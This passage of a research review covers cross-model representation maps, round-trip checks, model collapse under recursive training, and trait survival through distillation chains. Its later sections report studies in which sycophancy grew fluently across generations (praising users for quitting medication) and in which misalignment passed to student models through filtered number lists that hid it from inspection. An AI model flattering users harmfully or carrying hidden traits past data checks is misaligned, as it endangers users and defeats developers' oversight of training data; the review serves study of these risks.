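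In *Canonicalizing Multimodal Contrastive Representation Learning*, Gupta, Kansal and colleagues (2026) found little of the loss that Alaux and colleagues found for word vectors. They studied models such as CLIP, SigLIP and FLAVA, which learn to give an image and its caption similar vectors. They fitted orthogonal maps from model A to B and from B to C, and compared the product of the two with a direct map from A to C on three collections of images. The composed map almost matched the direct one for every trio of models, and in some cases did better.

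Gupta and colleagues suggest that the stronger geometry of the middle model, B, carries through the chain, but this can be true only in a limited sense. The product of two rotations is another rotation, so going through B cannot change how A's vectors are arranged relative to one another. The composed map also cannot have a lower squared error than the direct map on the images used to fit the direct map, because the direct map is the rotation that minimizes that error. The composed map can do better on new images, on captions or on classification if the route through B happens to give a better estimate of the rotation that works in general.

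The contrast with word vectors probably arises partly because the image–text models are much closer to being rotations of each other. The paper gives a theoretical argument for this. If two models assign the same similarities to images and captions, and the examples are varied enough, a linear map must connect the two spaces. All vectors in these models have length 1, so the map must also preserve lengths, which makes it orthogonal. No comparable constraint links Finnish and English word vectors, since each set comes from different text in a language with its own grammar.

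The matches are cleaner too. Two models that process the same photograph give an exact pair, while a word often has several translations or none, and in the experiments of Alaux and colleagues the program had to guess the pairs. Much of the scoring is also less strict. A mapped image of a dog counts as correct if it lands near any image of the same breed, but a mapped word counts only if the nearest word is a correct translation. Gupta and colleagues say that they have not shown benefits for finer-grained search. No experiment has separated these causes, so the result is good evidence for chains of similar models with exact pairs and much weaker evidence for other chains.

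Rotations were better links for the concept as a whole than more flexible maps were. General linear maps and small neural networks, fitted on images, brought the image vectors a little closer to their targets than rotations did. But they transferred badly to captions and disturbed the relation between images and text, which made classification worse.

### Why a round trip proves little

A vector translated along a chain and back can return to its starting point even if the maps are wrong. This property, called *cycle consistency*, can be checked without matched examples, which developers often lack at the far end of a chain. Suppose the correct map is a rotation by 30 degrees and the fitted map is a rotation by 40. Every vector of length 1 then lands 0.17 away from where it should. If the return map is a rotation by −40 degrees, the exact inverse of the fitted map, every vector still returns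 exactly to its start and the check shows no error.

The same happens with any orthogonal map, since $QQ^{\top}=I$ for every orthogonal Q. A map that turns "honest" into "dishonest" therefore passes a round-trip test as easily as the right one. Gupta and colleagues recognised that their return maps were exact inverses by construction, so they fitted the two directions on separately drawn random samples, each with 95% of the training pairs. Accuracy after the round trip nearly matched the original accuracy. But two such samples share at least 90% of all the training pairs, so this result mainly shows that the fit is stable.

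In *A Unifying Framework for Concept-Based Representational Similarity*, Dhimoila, Picard and colleagues (2026) directly tested whether cycle consistency indicates alignment. They trained sparse autoencoders, which break vectors down into interpretable features, on three image models and computed two scores. *Translation* measures how well the features convert one model's vector into the other's. *Concept consistency* measures whether each feature means the same thing in both models.

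Autoencoders trained to make round trips succeed scored 0.072 for translation and 0.000 for concept consistency. Autoencoders trained only to reconstruct each model's own vectors scored 0.137 and 0.000 on the same measures. The team proves that when all the maps are linear, the round-trip goal does not connect the models. Its best solution is to compress each model's vectors separately.

A poor round trip doesn't prove that the map is poor, either. A version trained on translation scored 0.728 for alignment, but its round trips recovered only 12% of the variation in the original vectors. The other versions recovered 40% to 60%, whether their alignment was good or almost absent. The error may come from the return trip, or from a step that has to process slightly unnatural vectors from the step before.

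The version trained on translation also scored only 0.217 for concept consistency, so a vector can end up close to the right place even though the features that describe it do not correspond.

The round trip is still useful as one condition among several. When Jha and colleagues trained one *vec2vec* translator without it, the share of correct matches fell from 91% to zero. Removing the condition on similarities between texts had the same effect. The round trip rules out translators that destroy information, and the other conditions rule out many that preserve it but put it in the wrong place.

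Hubs have the same weakness. In the hub of Achara and colleagues, all routes between two models agree because the middle terms cancel, which happens for any rotations, including wrong ones. If one model's map into the hub swaps flattery with sincere praise, every route from that model makes the same swap. In the team's hardest test, which used outlines in place of all the training images and had no other models in the hub, accuracy between two models fell to 3.5% on a task with 100 classes, although the hub remained just as consistent.

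When maps are fitted separately, a developer can detect some errors by comparing the direct route between two models with the route through a third. If the two routes send a vector to different places, at least one of the maps must be wrong. A hub removes that disagreement but not necessarily the error, so the developer needs to test the maps on matched examples that were not used to fit them.

Matched examples also help in training, and few are needed. With one matched pair per 100 examples, the autoencoders of Dhimoila and colleagues scored 0.732 for translation and 0.795 for concept consistency, at least as good as with full pairing. With one per 1,000, the scores fell to 0.602 and 0.544.

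## Training each model on the output of the last

When a developer trains a new model on the previous model's output, the link error enters the new model's weights, whereas mapping between representation spaces leaves the models unchanged. The new model then generates the training data for the next one. Over several generations, the models can lose quality or variety, which researchers call model collapse.

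*AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (Shumailov et al., 2024) drew wide attention to the problem and traced it to three sources of error. Finite samples cause *statistical error*, because a model that sees only part of what its predecessor could produce will get some frequencies wrong. Limited capacity causes *expressivity error*. For example, a single bell curve cannot reproduce data with two peaks, however many examples it is fitted to. Imperfect training causes *approximation error*, for instance when the training method favours some solutions over others that fit equally well. Expressivity error alone would occur only once, since the second model could copy the first exactly. Approximation error is more likely to recur in the same direction, because developers tend to reuse their training methods.

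### A shrinking spread and a vanishing case

Suppose the warmth of a model's replies follows a Gaussian distribution, or bell curve. A new model learns the curve from 100 of these replies, the next learns it from 100 replies by the new model, and so on. Each uses maximum likelihood, which means choosing the mean and variance that make the sample most probable. This method measures the spread around the sample's own average, and a sample always lies closer to its own average than to the true mean. The estimated variance is therefore too small on average by a factor of (*n* − 1)/*n*, a familiar result that Turgeman and Tirer (2026), in *Model Collapse Is Avoidable Even as Real Data Vanishes*, recover from a more general formula. After 100 generations, the chain keeps on average

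$$\left(1-\frac{1}{100}\right)^{100}\approx 0.37$$

or 37% of the original variance. A typical chain keeps much less, because a few lucky chains pull the average up. The median is about 13%. The centre of the curve also moves, typically by 0.8 of the original standard deviation.

Dividing by *n* − 1 instead of *n* removes the bias, so the variance averaged across chains stays at 100% of its original value, but the median chain's variance still falls to about 36% after 100 generations. Shumailov and colleagues prove that the variance of such a chain goes to zero with probability one.

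Larger samples slow this process. According to the supplement to *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*, the expected squared distance from the original curve grows in proportion to the number of generations divided by the sample size. The typical distance therefore grows with the square root of the number of generations, as it does for independent random errors. With 10,000 samples per generation, it is about 0.12 standard deviations after 100 generations. For the distance to stay bounded forever, the sample size would have to grow faster than the number of generations.

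Rare cases can disappear. Suppose one training example in 1,000 shows sincere but excessive praise. A random set of 1,000 examples has about a 37% chance (0.999^1000) of containing none of these. If the next model only reproduces the frequencies in its data, the case cannot return without an outside source. The probability that it has disappeared rises to 73% by the fifth generation and 84% by the tenth. Eventually, all the examples in the dataset are of one kind, and the probability that a given kind is the one left equals its original frequency. The rare case therefore disappears in about 999 chains out of 1,000 and fills the whole dataset in the remaining one. Its average frequency across all the chains stays at 0.1%, so the average would not reveal the loss.

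Sampling alone seriously threatens only very rare concepts. A concept with 1,000 examples in every generation will usually survive for a thousand generations. Real models can also generalise, so they may produce a case that their data lacked. But they can systematically underproduce rare cases, as they do at low temperatures. If each model writes 10% fewer rare cases than its predecessor, 12% remain after 20 generations, however large the datasets are.

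### The experiment with Wikipedia text

Shumailov and colleagues tested the effect on OPT-125m, a Meta language model with 125 million parameters. They fine-tuned it on Wikipedia articles, cut the articles into blocks of 64 tokens, and had the model write the next 64 tokens after each block. These continuations became the training set for the next generation. The prompts always came from the original articles, and the team used original text to choose the base model for later generations. Both choices tied later generations to the original text, which should have weakened the effect.

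The team measured *perplexity*, the number of equally likely tokens that would leave a model as uncertain as it is about the test text. Fine-tuning on real articles lowered it from 115 to 34. When later training sets contained no original data, perplexity rose by 20 to 28 points. It rose only slightly when the team added a random 10% of the original data at every generation.

The deterioration was more visible in the samples than in these figures. Given a passage on medieval church towers, the original model continued with Revival architecture. The fifth-generation model listed languages, and the ninth-generation model listed jackrabbits by the colour of their tails. Later models produced more text to which the original model assigned high probability, but also some that it would almost never have produced. The chain lost rare material and added new errors. Penalising repetition did not help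 and doubled the perplexity.

This is good evidence that a short chain can degrade badly, but weaker evidence about how quickly current models would do so. The model was small, and the team generated text with beam search, which looks for the most probable continuation and so tends to leave out unusual ones.

### What counts as collapse

Shumailov and colleagues distinguish early collapse, in which a model loses rare cases, from late collapse, in which its output bears little resemblance to the original data and often has far less variety. Other researchers use "collapse" differently. *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues, 2024) identifies at least four meanings and uses the first in its theory: error that grows without limit, output that shrinks to one or a few types, output that becomes uniform, and artefacts that grow stronger over generations. *When Does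 Model Collapse Occur in Structured Interactive Learning?* (Wu, Zhou and Su, 2026) instead divides a model's error by that of a model trained on the same amount of real data, and defines collapse as this ratio growing without limit.

*Context Collapse* (2026) also points out that the average error over all possible chains can grow without limit even though the error of each single chain stays bounded. In Gaussian chains that use the unbiased estimator, each chain's variance shrinks until its curve practically stops moving, at some finite distance from the original. The average keeps growing because a few chains wander very far. The typical outcome matters more than the average to a developer who has only one chain, unless the rare outcomes would be disastrous.

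Researchers also disagree about how realistic it is to replace all the old data at each generation. Vu, Reeves and Wenger consider it impractical in *What Happens When Generative AI Models Train Recursively on Each Other's Outputs?* (2026). According to published descriptions, the developers of the Llama, GPT and Phi models reused old datasets and added new ones, though most developers have released few such details since 2023.

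This objection is strong for a whole training corpus but weaker for a single concept. A developer might keep all its old web text and still have each new model rewrite the examples of how to respond to requests for praise. The examples that shape how models handle flattery would then be replaced each time, even though the corpus as a whole accumulates.

### Replacing old data or keeping it

Gerstgrasser and colleagues compared the two practices in a case simple enough for exact formulas. A linear model learns to predict a number from *d* features, using T examples whose labels contain random noise with variance σ². It then labels the same examples itself, new noise enters, and the next model learns from the result. If each generation's data replace the old, the expected squared error after *n* generations is

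$$E_{\text{replace}}=\frac{\sigma^2 d}{T-d-1}\times n$$

a result the team takes from earlier work by Dohmatob and colleagues. If the developer keeps all the old data and adds the new, it is

$$E_{\text{accumulate}}=\frac{\sigma^2 d}{T-d-1}\times\left(1+\frac14+\frac19+\dots+\frac1{n^2}\right)$$

Under replacement, every generation adds the same amount of noise, and nothing removes the old noise. Under accumulation, the data from generation *i* make up only 1/*i* of the training set when they are added, so their noise moves the model by 1/*i* as much and adds 1/*i*² as much squared error. The total squared error therefore never exceeds π²/6, or about 1.64, times what one generation adds under replacement.

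Accumulation also produces larger training sets, which might explain its advantage, so the team considered a third practice. In this one, the developer discards the old data but has each model generate a synthetic set as large as the accumulated one would have been. The table gives the squared error as a multiple of the first model's.

| Generations | Replace | Replace with ever larger sets | Accumulate |
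|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 10 | 2.9 | 1.55 |
| 100 | 100 | 5.2 | 1.63 |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 7.5 | 1.64 |

Larger synthetic sets slow the growth of the error but don't stop it. The original data keep the error bounded. A bounded error can still be a poor result, because the same number of real examples would have driven it towards zero. The accumulating chain would therefore count as collapsed by the standard of Wu and colleagues.

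Experiments with neural networks mostly agreed with the theory. Gerstgrasser and colleagues trained language models with 9 to 125 million parameters from scratch on simple children's stories written by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Replacing the data raised the test error at every model size, and the error rose faster at a temperature of 0.3 than at 1. Accumulating data kept the error level or lowered it. In a chain of models that generate the shapes of molecules, most of the increase in error under replacement came in the first synthetic generation, while accumulation kept the error roughly constant.

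The results for a chain of models that generate faces were less reassuring. Under replacement, all the faces eventually looked the same. The error still rose under accumulation, though much more slowly, and the images continued to vary in major respects, such as gender. But less common features, like glasses and other accessories, seemed to disappear even though the original data stayed in the training set.

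*When Models Don't Collapse* (Barzilai and Shamir, 2025) gives conditions under which accumulation is safe for a wide range of models trained by maximum likelihood. Small changes in a model's parameters must change its probabilities smoothly. Any output that is possible under one setting of the parameters must be possible under all of them, and the data must contain some information about every parameter. If the number of samples per generation, *n*, is large enough, the parameter error stays within a constant multiple of $1/\sqrt{n}$ with high probability, whatever the number of generations. The required *n* grows slowly, with powers of the logarithm of the number of generations. The guarantee holds even as the real data shrink to a negligible share of the total.

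Barzilai and Shamir also constructed counterexamples in which accumulation fails. For any sample size, there is a family of distributions for which the first model is excellent but the second has a fixed chance of being bad. In another family, collapse eventually occurs at any sample size. In both, the original data stay in the training set, and maximum likelihood would find the true distribution given enough real data. These examples show that accumulation doesn't always prevent collapse, but not how often real models behave this way. Barzilai and Shamir believe that neural networks mostly satisfy their conditions, at least approximately.

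### How fresh data reduces old errors

A developer can also add fresh data, meaning new data from the original source, at every generation. Suppose fresh data make up a share *a* of each training set and the previous model's output makes up the rest. If the true probability of an output is *p* and the previous model gives it *p* + Δ, the mixture contains it with probability

$$a\,p+(1-a)(p+\Delta)=p+(1-a)\Delta$$

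Mixing therefore multiplies an inherited difference by 1 − *a*, which is the error growth factor L, and multiplies the squared difference by (1 − *a*)².

Khelifa, Turner and Venkataramanan (2026), in *Quantifying Error Propagation and Model Collapse in Diffusion Models*, apply this to diffusion models, which generate images by removing noise step by step. They measure drift D with a squared distance between probability distributions, the χ² divergence. For a chain of many generations, they prove that

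$$D+C\asymp\sum_{m\ge 0}(1-a)^{2m}\,\varepsilon_m^2$$

where $\varepsilon_m^2$ is the squared training error from *m* generations ago, C is a constant and ≍ means equal up to constant factors. With 10% fresh data, an error from five generations ago still has 35% of its original weight. With 50%, it has 0.1%.

| Fresh share *a* | Sum of the weights | Squared drift if the same error recurs |
|---|---|---|
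| 0.1 | 5.3 | 100 |
| 0.5 | 1.3 | 4 |
| 0.9 | 1.01 | 1.2 |

The middle column sums the weights for an error of constant size. It is not a proven limit on drift, because the theorem covers only small errors whose total over an endless chain is finite, which means they must fade over time. For errors that persist, Khelifa and colleagues prove only that the drift cannot vanish. In simulations, the generated distribution spread out steadily over 20 generations with 10% fresh data but stayed stable with 90%.

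The last column follows from the basic bound for chains. If every model makes an error of the same size and direction, the drift approaches 1/*a* times that error. With 10% fresh data, the drift approaches ten times the error, and the squared drift approaches 100 times the squared error. Fresh data therefore protects much better against errors that vary than against a constant bias.

Khelifa, Turner and Venkataramanan (2026) study a bias of this kind in *Recursively Trained Diffusion Models*. Diffusion models usually stop just before they have removed all the noise, because the last step is numerically unstable. Even a perfectly trained model therefore produces slightly blurred output, and each generation blurs it again. If a share *a* of each generation's training data is fresh, the chain settles into a mixture in which a share *a* of the output has been blurred once, a share *a*(1 − *a*)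 twice, and so on. The average number of rounds is 1/*a*, or ten with 10% fresh data. Blurring affects fine structure, such as separate peaks in the data, much more than the overall average and spread. If language models lose concepts in a similar way, the distinction between tact and flattery would fade before the one between praise and criticism. Khelifa and colleagues prove that stopping closer to the end with each generation removes the compounding, provided the models are otherwise perfect.

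### How little fresh data is enough

Turgeman and Tirer combine accumulation with fresh data. Every batch contains some real and some synthetic examples, the developer cannot tell them apart, and each model learns a Gaussian from everything collected so far. Let $a_t$ be the expected share of real examples in batch *t*, $n_t$ the size of the batch, and $N_{t+1}$ the size of the whole collection once the batch is in it. The estimates converge to the truth if and only if

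$$\sum_{t=1}^{\infty} a_t\,\frac{n_t}{N_{t+1}}=\infty$$

Each term is the newly added real data as a share of the whole collection. Any constant share of real data in the batches, however small, satisfies the condition. The chain can reach zero error, rather than a fixed level of drift, because its training set keeps growing and each new error has less effect.

The share of real data can even fall towards zero if it falls slowly enough. With batches of equal size, a decline like 1/ln *t* is slow enough, but one like 1/√*t* is too fast. By the thousandth batch, the first gives a share of about 14% and the second about 3%. By the millionth, the shares are about 7% and 0.1%.

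Convergence can also take too long to be useful. When real data make up more than half of each batch, the squared error falls as fast as it would with real data alone, apart from a constant factor. Below half, it falls in proportion to $N^{-2a}$, where $N$ is the size of the collection and $a$ is the share of real data. Halving the squared error then takes 32 times as much data when 10% is real, and about $10^{15}$ times as much when 1% is real. In simulations with 10% real data, the error rose by 25% before it began to fall. If the developer could identify and discard every synthetic example, a collection of a million with 5% to 10% real data would be about 1,000 times as useful for estimating the mean.

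The researchers also trained a chain of diffusion models on small photographs. As the theory predicts, more real data gave better images at every generation. But when most of the new data were synthetic, improvement stopped at some point, which the Gaussian theory does not predict. They suggest their simple model and training method may be the cause.

### Rare cases inside a category that survives

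A category can keep its size while its most typical members become rarer. *Predicting Rare-Mode Collapse in Recursive Generative Training from Single-Generation Calibration* (Zhang, Du and Luhan, 2026) reports this in a chain of models that generate pictures of clothing and accessories. After six generations, a classifier still labelled more than a fifth of the images as bags, but the share of the most typical bags had fallen to 57% of its original level. The researchers had added noise to some of the synthetic data between generations, which pushed other items into the classifier's bag category and moved typical bags away from the category's centre.

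A developer who counts only the replies a classifier labels as flattery could miss the same change. The count might stay level while borderline cases replace clear cases of insincere praise. To detect this, the developer has to track the clear cases separately.

The study's main aim was to predict such losses without running long chains. The researchers trained many single models on sets with different numbers of rare examples and measured how often each model reproduced the rare cases. They then used ordinary counting rules to calculate the probability of finding a given number of rare examples in the next training set. They repeated this calculation six times to forecast the risk that the typical cases would fall below half their original share.

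For nine of ten models that generate points on a plane, the forecasts were off by an average of 2.6 to 5.7 percentage points. For the tenth, the average error was 16.4 points because the model's behaviour changed over the generations. A test of one link can therefore predict a chain quite well if the link keeps responding the same way. The training sets contained only 128 examples, so these results concern the method more than how fast large models lose rare cases.

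### Models that learn from several others

Text on the web comes from many models, so a new model may learn from its competitors' output as well as its own. Wu and colleagues represent this as a network with an arrow from each source to every model that learns from it. The stable sources are real data and models that never retrain. For linear regression and a broad class of related methods, they prove that a model collapses, by their definition, if it belongs to a group that no stable source reaches or if it learns from such a group, directly or through other models.

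In one example, three models learn only from one another, and a fourth learns from real data and from one of the three. The fourth collapses too, even if nearly all its data are real. In another example, a model that never retrains supplies training data to several others, and none of them collapses. If this model begins to learn from one of the others, it stops being a stable source, and all the models collapse.

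The theorem describes an endless chain, but the damage may be small in practice. Suppose the closed group drifts at random by 0.02 per generation, which adds up to about 0.2 after 100 generations. A model that takes 10% of its data from the group and the rest from the original source inherits a drift of only about 0.02. Stability also doesn't guarantee accuracy, because a model that never retrains adds no new mistakes but keeps passing on its old ones.

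Learning from other models can also help. Vu and colleagues analyse developers who each have some private data, share some public data, and train on one another's published output. They find, in theory and in experiments with language models, that a model can pick up concepts from private data it never saw. In their regression theory, even if every model starts out biased, all of them can lose that bias this way. But the models also become more alike. A developer who checks for drift by comparing its model with a competitor's will see less and less disagreement, even if both models are moving away from what people mean.

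### Verifiers in place of fresh data

Instead of adding fresh data, a developer can have an outside verifier check the synthetic data and discard the examples it rejects. The verifier might be a person, a program that runs generated code, or a proof checker. Its verdicts add information from outside the chain, so the data processing inequality no longer applies. Barzilai and Shamir cite several studies in which even minimal feedback from the ground truth substantially reduced the risk of collapse.

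A simple calculation indicates how good the verifier must be. Suppose each model turns a correct example into a wrong one with probability *e* and copies wrong examples faithfully. The verifier accepts a wrong example *r* times as often as a correct one. Filtering multiplies the odds that an example is wrong by *r*, and the share of wrong examples in the models' output then settles at

$$\frac{e}{1-r}\qquad\text{if } e<1-r$$

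With *e* = 0.02 and no verifier, 64% of the examples are wrong after 50 generations. If a verifier accepts 90% of correct examples and 30% of wrong ones, *r* is one third, and the share of wrong examples never exceeds 3%. If it accepts 81% of wrong ones instead, *r* is 0.9, and the share approaches 20%. If *r* is 0.98 or higher, the share approaches 100%. For small *e*, a verifier limits the build-up of errors about as well as a fresh share of 1 − *r*, so a verifier with *r* = 0.9 is about as effective as 10% fresh data.

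*r* can differ between kinds of error. A verifier might catch nearly all insults but miss nearly all flattery, so *r* is close to 1 for flattery and those errors accumulate almost unchecked. Such gaps are especially likely if the verifier is a language model trained on the same data as the models it checks. If the developer replaces the verifier with a newer model from the chain at each generation, its standard can drift along with theirs.

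Verifiers also cannot restore what a chain has lost, because they only choose among the examples that the current model writes. They can even speed up the loss. If a verifier accepts correct but unusual examples only 80% as often as ordinary ones, their share of the training data falls to about 11% of its original level after ten generations. A developer who relies on a verifier therefore still needs some fresh data, which can bring back the rare cases it wants to keep.

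## Whether traits survive repeated distillation

A chain of distilled models can keep a particular ability or habit even as it loses variety overall, and it can also lose only that one trait. Several groups have tracked individual traits through such chains.

### Distilling through models of intermediate size

A small student often learns poorly from a much larger teacher. In 2020, Mirzadeh and colleagues tried to fix this in image networks by having the large model train a medium-sized one, which then trained the small one. Yim, Ko and Bharadawaj (2026), in *Beyond One-Step Distillation*, applied the same method to two families of language models, GPT-2 and OPT. They measured perplexity and ROUGE-L, which scores the overlap between a model's answer and one written by a person.

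| Route (parameters) | ROUGE-L (higher is better) | Perplexity (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2: 1.5B → 120M | 24.6 | 23.9 |
| GPT-2: 1.5B → 760M → 120M | 27.2 | 21.6 |
| GPT-2: 1.5B → 760M → 340M → 120M | 24.1 | 22.3 |
| OPT: 13B → 1.3B | 26.7 | 13.8 |
| OPT: 13B → 6.7B → 1.3B | 30.6 | 12.5 |
| OPT: 13B → 6.7B → 2.7B → 1.3B | 30.5 | 11.9 |

Adding one intermediate model improved perplexity and ROUGE-L in both the GPT-2 and OPT families. With two intermediate models, the GPT-2 student's ROUGE-L was slightly lower than with direct distillation, despite the abstract's claim that several steps always help. The OPT student's perplexity improved again, while its ROUGE-L hardly changed.

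Adding links can reduce drift, because a link's error depends on how different its two models are. Suppose a direct link has an error of 0.10, and replacing it with two shorter links gives errors of 0.04 each. With a growth factor of 1, the total error is at most 0.08. Three links with errors of 0.035 each could produce a total of up to 0.105, which is more than the direct link's 0.10.

The scores are rough evidence for this. The test had 500 prompts, and Yim and colleagues report one score for each route. Two students of the same 760M model scored 26.3 (340M) and 27.2 (120M), so differences of about a point may be noise. Some OPT students also beat their 13B teacher, which scored 29.2. They can because ROUGE-L compares answers with human text, so it measures answer quality, not how many of the teacher's distinctions survived.

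The training method may have removed some traits. Yim and colleagues minimised the KL divergence with teacher and student swapped, which averages over the student's answers instead of the teacher's. Suppose the teacher gives an unusual but valid answer 10% of the time and the student gives it 0.1% of the time. The ordinary divergence is 0.37, but the swapped one is only 0.10, and it stays below 0.11 even if the student never gives the answer. The swapped divergence keeps students from imitating the teacher's unlikely mistakes, but it penalises them little for losing rare correct answers.

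### Self-distillation as growing regularisation

In self-distillation, teacher and student have the same size and design. In 2020, Mobahi, Farajtabar and Bartlett analysed repeated self-distillation for kernel regression, which fits a function to data by combining many patterns. Each student learns only from its predecessor's predictions, and every round applies *regularisation*, a penalty that keeps the fitted function simple.

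In a simplified version with a fixed penalty λ, a pattern of strength *s* in the data keeps this share of its original size after *k* rounds:

$$\left(\frac{s}{s+\lambda}\right)^k$$

With λ = 1, a pattern of strength 99 keeps 90% of its size after ten rounds, one of strength 9 keeps 35%, and one of strength 1 keeps 0.1%. A few rounds can make the model more accurate, because much of the noise in the data lies in weak patterns. Too many rounds also remove weak patterns that are real, and eventually leave little of any pattern.

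This theory does not include any pressure toward a particular kind of output. If every round adds a cue that favours one kind of output, self-distillation can shift a model toward that output instead of simplifying the model.

### Seven traits over many generations

In *Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent*, Roe, Sanderson and colleagues (2026) tested whether a trait grows when each model trains on its predecessor's output. (An operation is idempotent if repeating it has no further effect.) They gave Qwen 3 and Llama 3 models of up to 70 billion parameters one of seven traits: mystical bliss, superstitious belief in luck, hopelessness, sycophancy, misanthropy, pessimism about NVIDIA shares, or misalignment induced with examples of reckless financial advice.

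Roe and colleagues used a small set of examples to produce the first model with the trait, the *seed model*. GPT-4o-mini then scored each later model's answers to 12 questions for the trait and for coherence, each on a scale from 1 to 100. The researchers counted a run as trait growth if the trait score in the fourth generation or later was at least 15 points above the seed model's.

The experiments used three training methods. In supervised training, each model learned to reproduce its predecessor's replies to people asking for advice. In document training, it learned from free-form texts its predecessor had written. In preference training, it learned to favour its predecessor's replies over the original model's. Each generation started either from a fresh copy of the original model or from its predecessor's weights.

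| Training | Fresh copy each generation | Weights carried over |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised | Traits mostly held or faded | Similar results for hopelessness |
| Documents | Growth in 12 of 270 runs | No growth |
| Preferences | Growth in one configuration, ending after the second generation | Frequent growth |

In supervised training, the outcome depended on tiny differences in the data. Belief in luck grew when the seed model had learned from 24 examples and each later model from 30 or 40. With 26 seed examples, the belief almost disappeared by the sixth generation. Larger training sets made traits more stable but not stronger. With 250 or 1,000 replies per generation, bliss stayed roughly constant, and in some chains it lasted for at least 20 generations.

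Roe and colleagues then reran a selection of supervised settings, including ones where a trait had grown, with new random choices. The trait grew in 43 of 170 runs when they kept the original seed model, but in only one of 170 when they also retrained it. The second figure may understate how often traits grow, because some retrained seed models never acquired the trait. For hopelessness, increasing the number of examples from 14 to 16 was enough to move the seed model from the team's 5% threshold to its 40% threshold.

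Document training covered only bliss, misalignment and pessimism about NVIDIA. In the cases the team highlights, traits grew with 30 documents per generation but held steady or declined with 50. This suggests that the growth came from chance in small samples more than from a general tendency of self-training.

When a trait grew stronger, it usually damaged the model's writing. Models with an extreme belief in luck ended up answering almost entirely in emojis, and models that expressed hopelessness repeated "I'm sorry". Such failures are easy to notice. Sycophancy was a worrying exception because the replies stayed fluent while praising users for stopping their medication or replacing surgery with essential oils.

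### Why preference training differs

The preference experiments used *direct preference optimisation*, or DPO. For each prompt, the developer supplies a preferred reply $y^+$ and a rejected reply $y^-$. Training then minimises

$$-\ln\sigma\!\left(\beta\left[\ln\frac{\pi(y^+)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^+)}-\ln\frac{\pi(y^-)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^-)}\right]\right)$$

Here π is the probability the model gives to a reply, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the probability under a fixed reference model, and σ converts any number into a value between 0 and 1. The loss falls when the model raises the preferred reply's probability, relative to the reference, by more than the rejected reply's. A larger β keeps the model closer to the reference.

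Roe and colleagues used the model at the start of each generation as the reference. When they carried weights over, the reference changed with each generation, so β limited drift from the previous model but not from the original model. Starting each generation from a fresh copy reset the reference to the original model.

Suppose a model gives superstitious advice in 10% of its replies, and each round of preference training raises the log-odds of such advice by 1. If each generation starts from the previous one's weights, the share rises to 23%, 45%, 69%, 86% and 94% over five generations. If each generation starts from a fresh copy of the original model, the share rises from 10% to 23% every time and goes no higher. Supervised training doesn't raise the share in this way, since a perfect student would match its teacher.

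The preference experiments covered bliss, belief in luck, misalignment and misanthropy. When weights were carried over from one generation to the next, bliss and belief in luck rose, and in some runs they reached an extreme. This happened across a wide range of settings. Coherence scores often stayed high, although sentences became much shorter.

Document training carried over the weights but produced no growth, so carrying them over is not enough to cause it. The preference data also have to keep pushing in the same direction. Roe and colleagues ensured this by always preferring the newer model's reply, as if users liked every update better than the original. Real users are less uniform, but they may consistently reward agreeable replies. Sycophancy could therefore plausibly grow, although the team did not include it in the preference experiments.

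### Traits that pass through unrelated data

In these chains, the trait was visible in the training data, so a developer could have looked for it and removed it. Cloud, Le and colleagues (2026) showed in *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data* that a trait can also pass through data with no visible connection to it, which they call *subliminal learning*.

In their main experiment, researchers used a system prompt, a set of instructions that precedes a conversation, to make GPT-4.1 nano favour owls. They had it continue lists of numbers, removed every reply that contained anything other than numbers, and trained a fresh copy of GPT-4.1 nano on the remaining replies. The new copy named the owl as its favourite animal more than 60% of the time, up from 12% before training. Training on numbers from a model without the owl prompt had no such effect.

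Harmful traits also passed through. The team trained GPT-4.1 on insecure code, which causes misbehaviour far beyond programming, and had it write lists of numbers. They removed 34 numbers with strong associations, such as 666. A student trained on the filtered lists gave misaligned answers to neutral questions about 10% of the time, roughly ten times as often as control models. When the teacher wrote solutions to school maths problems instead, the figure was about 8%, even though the team had removed wrong answers and any sign of misalignment.

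The numbers do not seem to contain a message that any model could read. When Cloud and colleagues put the same numbers in a prompt instead of training on them, the model's preferences did not change. Transfer also failed between different models, except between GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o, which reportedly started from the same weights. Teacher and student apparently need the same base model, or bases that behave almost identically. This condition may be less strict when the prompts cover a broad range of subjects, since *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) cites evidence of transfer between different models in that case.

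### Why a shared base matters

Suppose teacher and student start with the same weights, and the teacher takes one small training step Δ that strengthens a trait. To a good approximation, its output on any other input changes by JΔ, where the matrix J records how strongly each output depends on each weight. The student then takes a small step to reduce the squared difference between its output and the teacher's. This step is proportional to $J^{\top}J\Delta$, and its inner product with the teacher's step is

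$$\Delta^{\top}J^{\top}J\Delta=\|J\Delta\|^2\ge 0$$

The student's step therefore never points away from the teacher's, whatever the input. If the teacher followed the gradient of some loss, the student's step also reduces that loss unless JΔ is zero. Cloud and colleagues prove a general version of this result.

For example, suppose a model has two weights, *a* and *b*. Its preference for owls depends on *a*, and its choice of numbers depends on *a* + *b*. The teacher raises *a* by 0.1, which also raises its number score by 0.1. A student that copies the number score by moving its weights the shortest distance raises both by 0.05, and so acquires half of the teacher's added preference for owls. In a different model, the number score might depend on *b* − *a*. Copying the same 0.1 increase in the score would then lower *a* by 0.05 and reduce the student's preference for owls.

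The theorem covers a single small training step, but real training takes many. *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting* (Kitkana and Arora, 2026) followed training over many steps in a small network that recognises handwritten digits. The network had ten outputs for the digits and three spare ones. The teacher learned the digits, and a student with the same starting weights learned to copy only the teacher's three spare outputs on images of random noise. Over 100 runs, the students recognised 55% of real digits on average, compared with 10% by chance.

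The direction that improved copying was almost at right angles to the direction that improved digit recognition, with an average cosine of 0.0075. But the cosine was positive at 78% of the steps, and this small bias added up. When Kitkana and Arora removed the shared component from each step, digit recognition dropped to chance while copying continued as before. A developer could do this only for a known trait, because the calculation requires examples of it.

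Filtering suspicious numbers is unlikely to work either. In the preliminary study *Instilling Behavior by Not Training on Specific Random Numbers*, Long and Paulo (2026) trained models on purely random numbers and could change the models' favourite animal by leaving selected numbers out of the training loss. The numbers that had this effect when left out differed between models and even between training runs with the same recipe.

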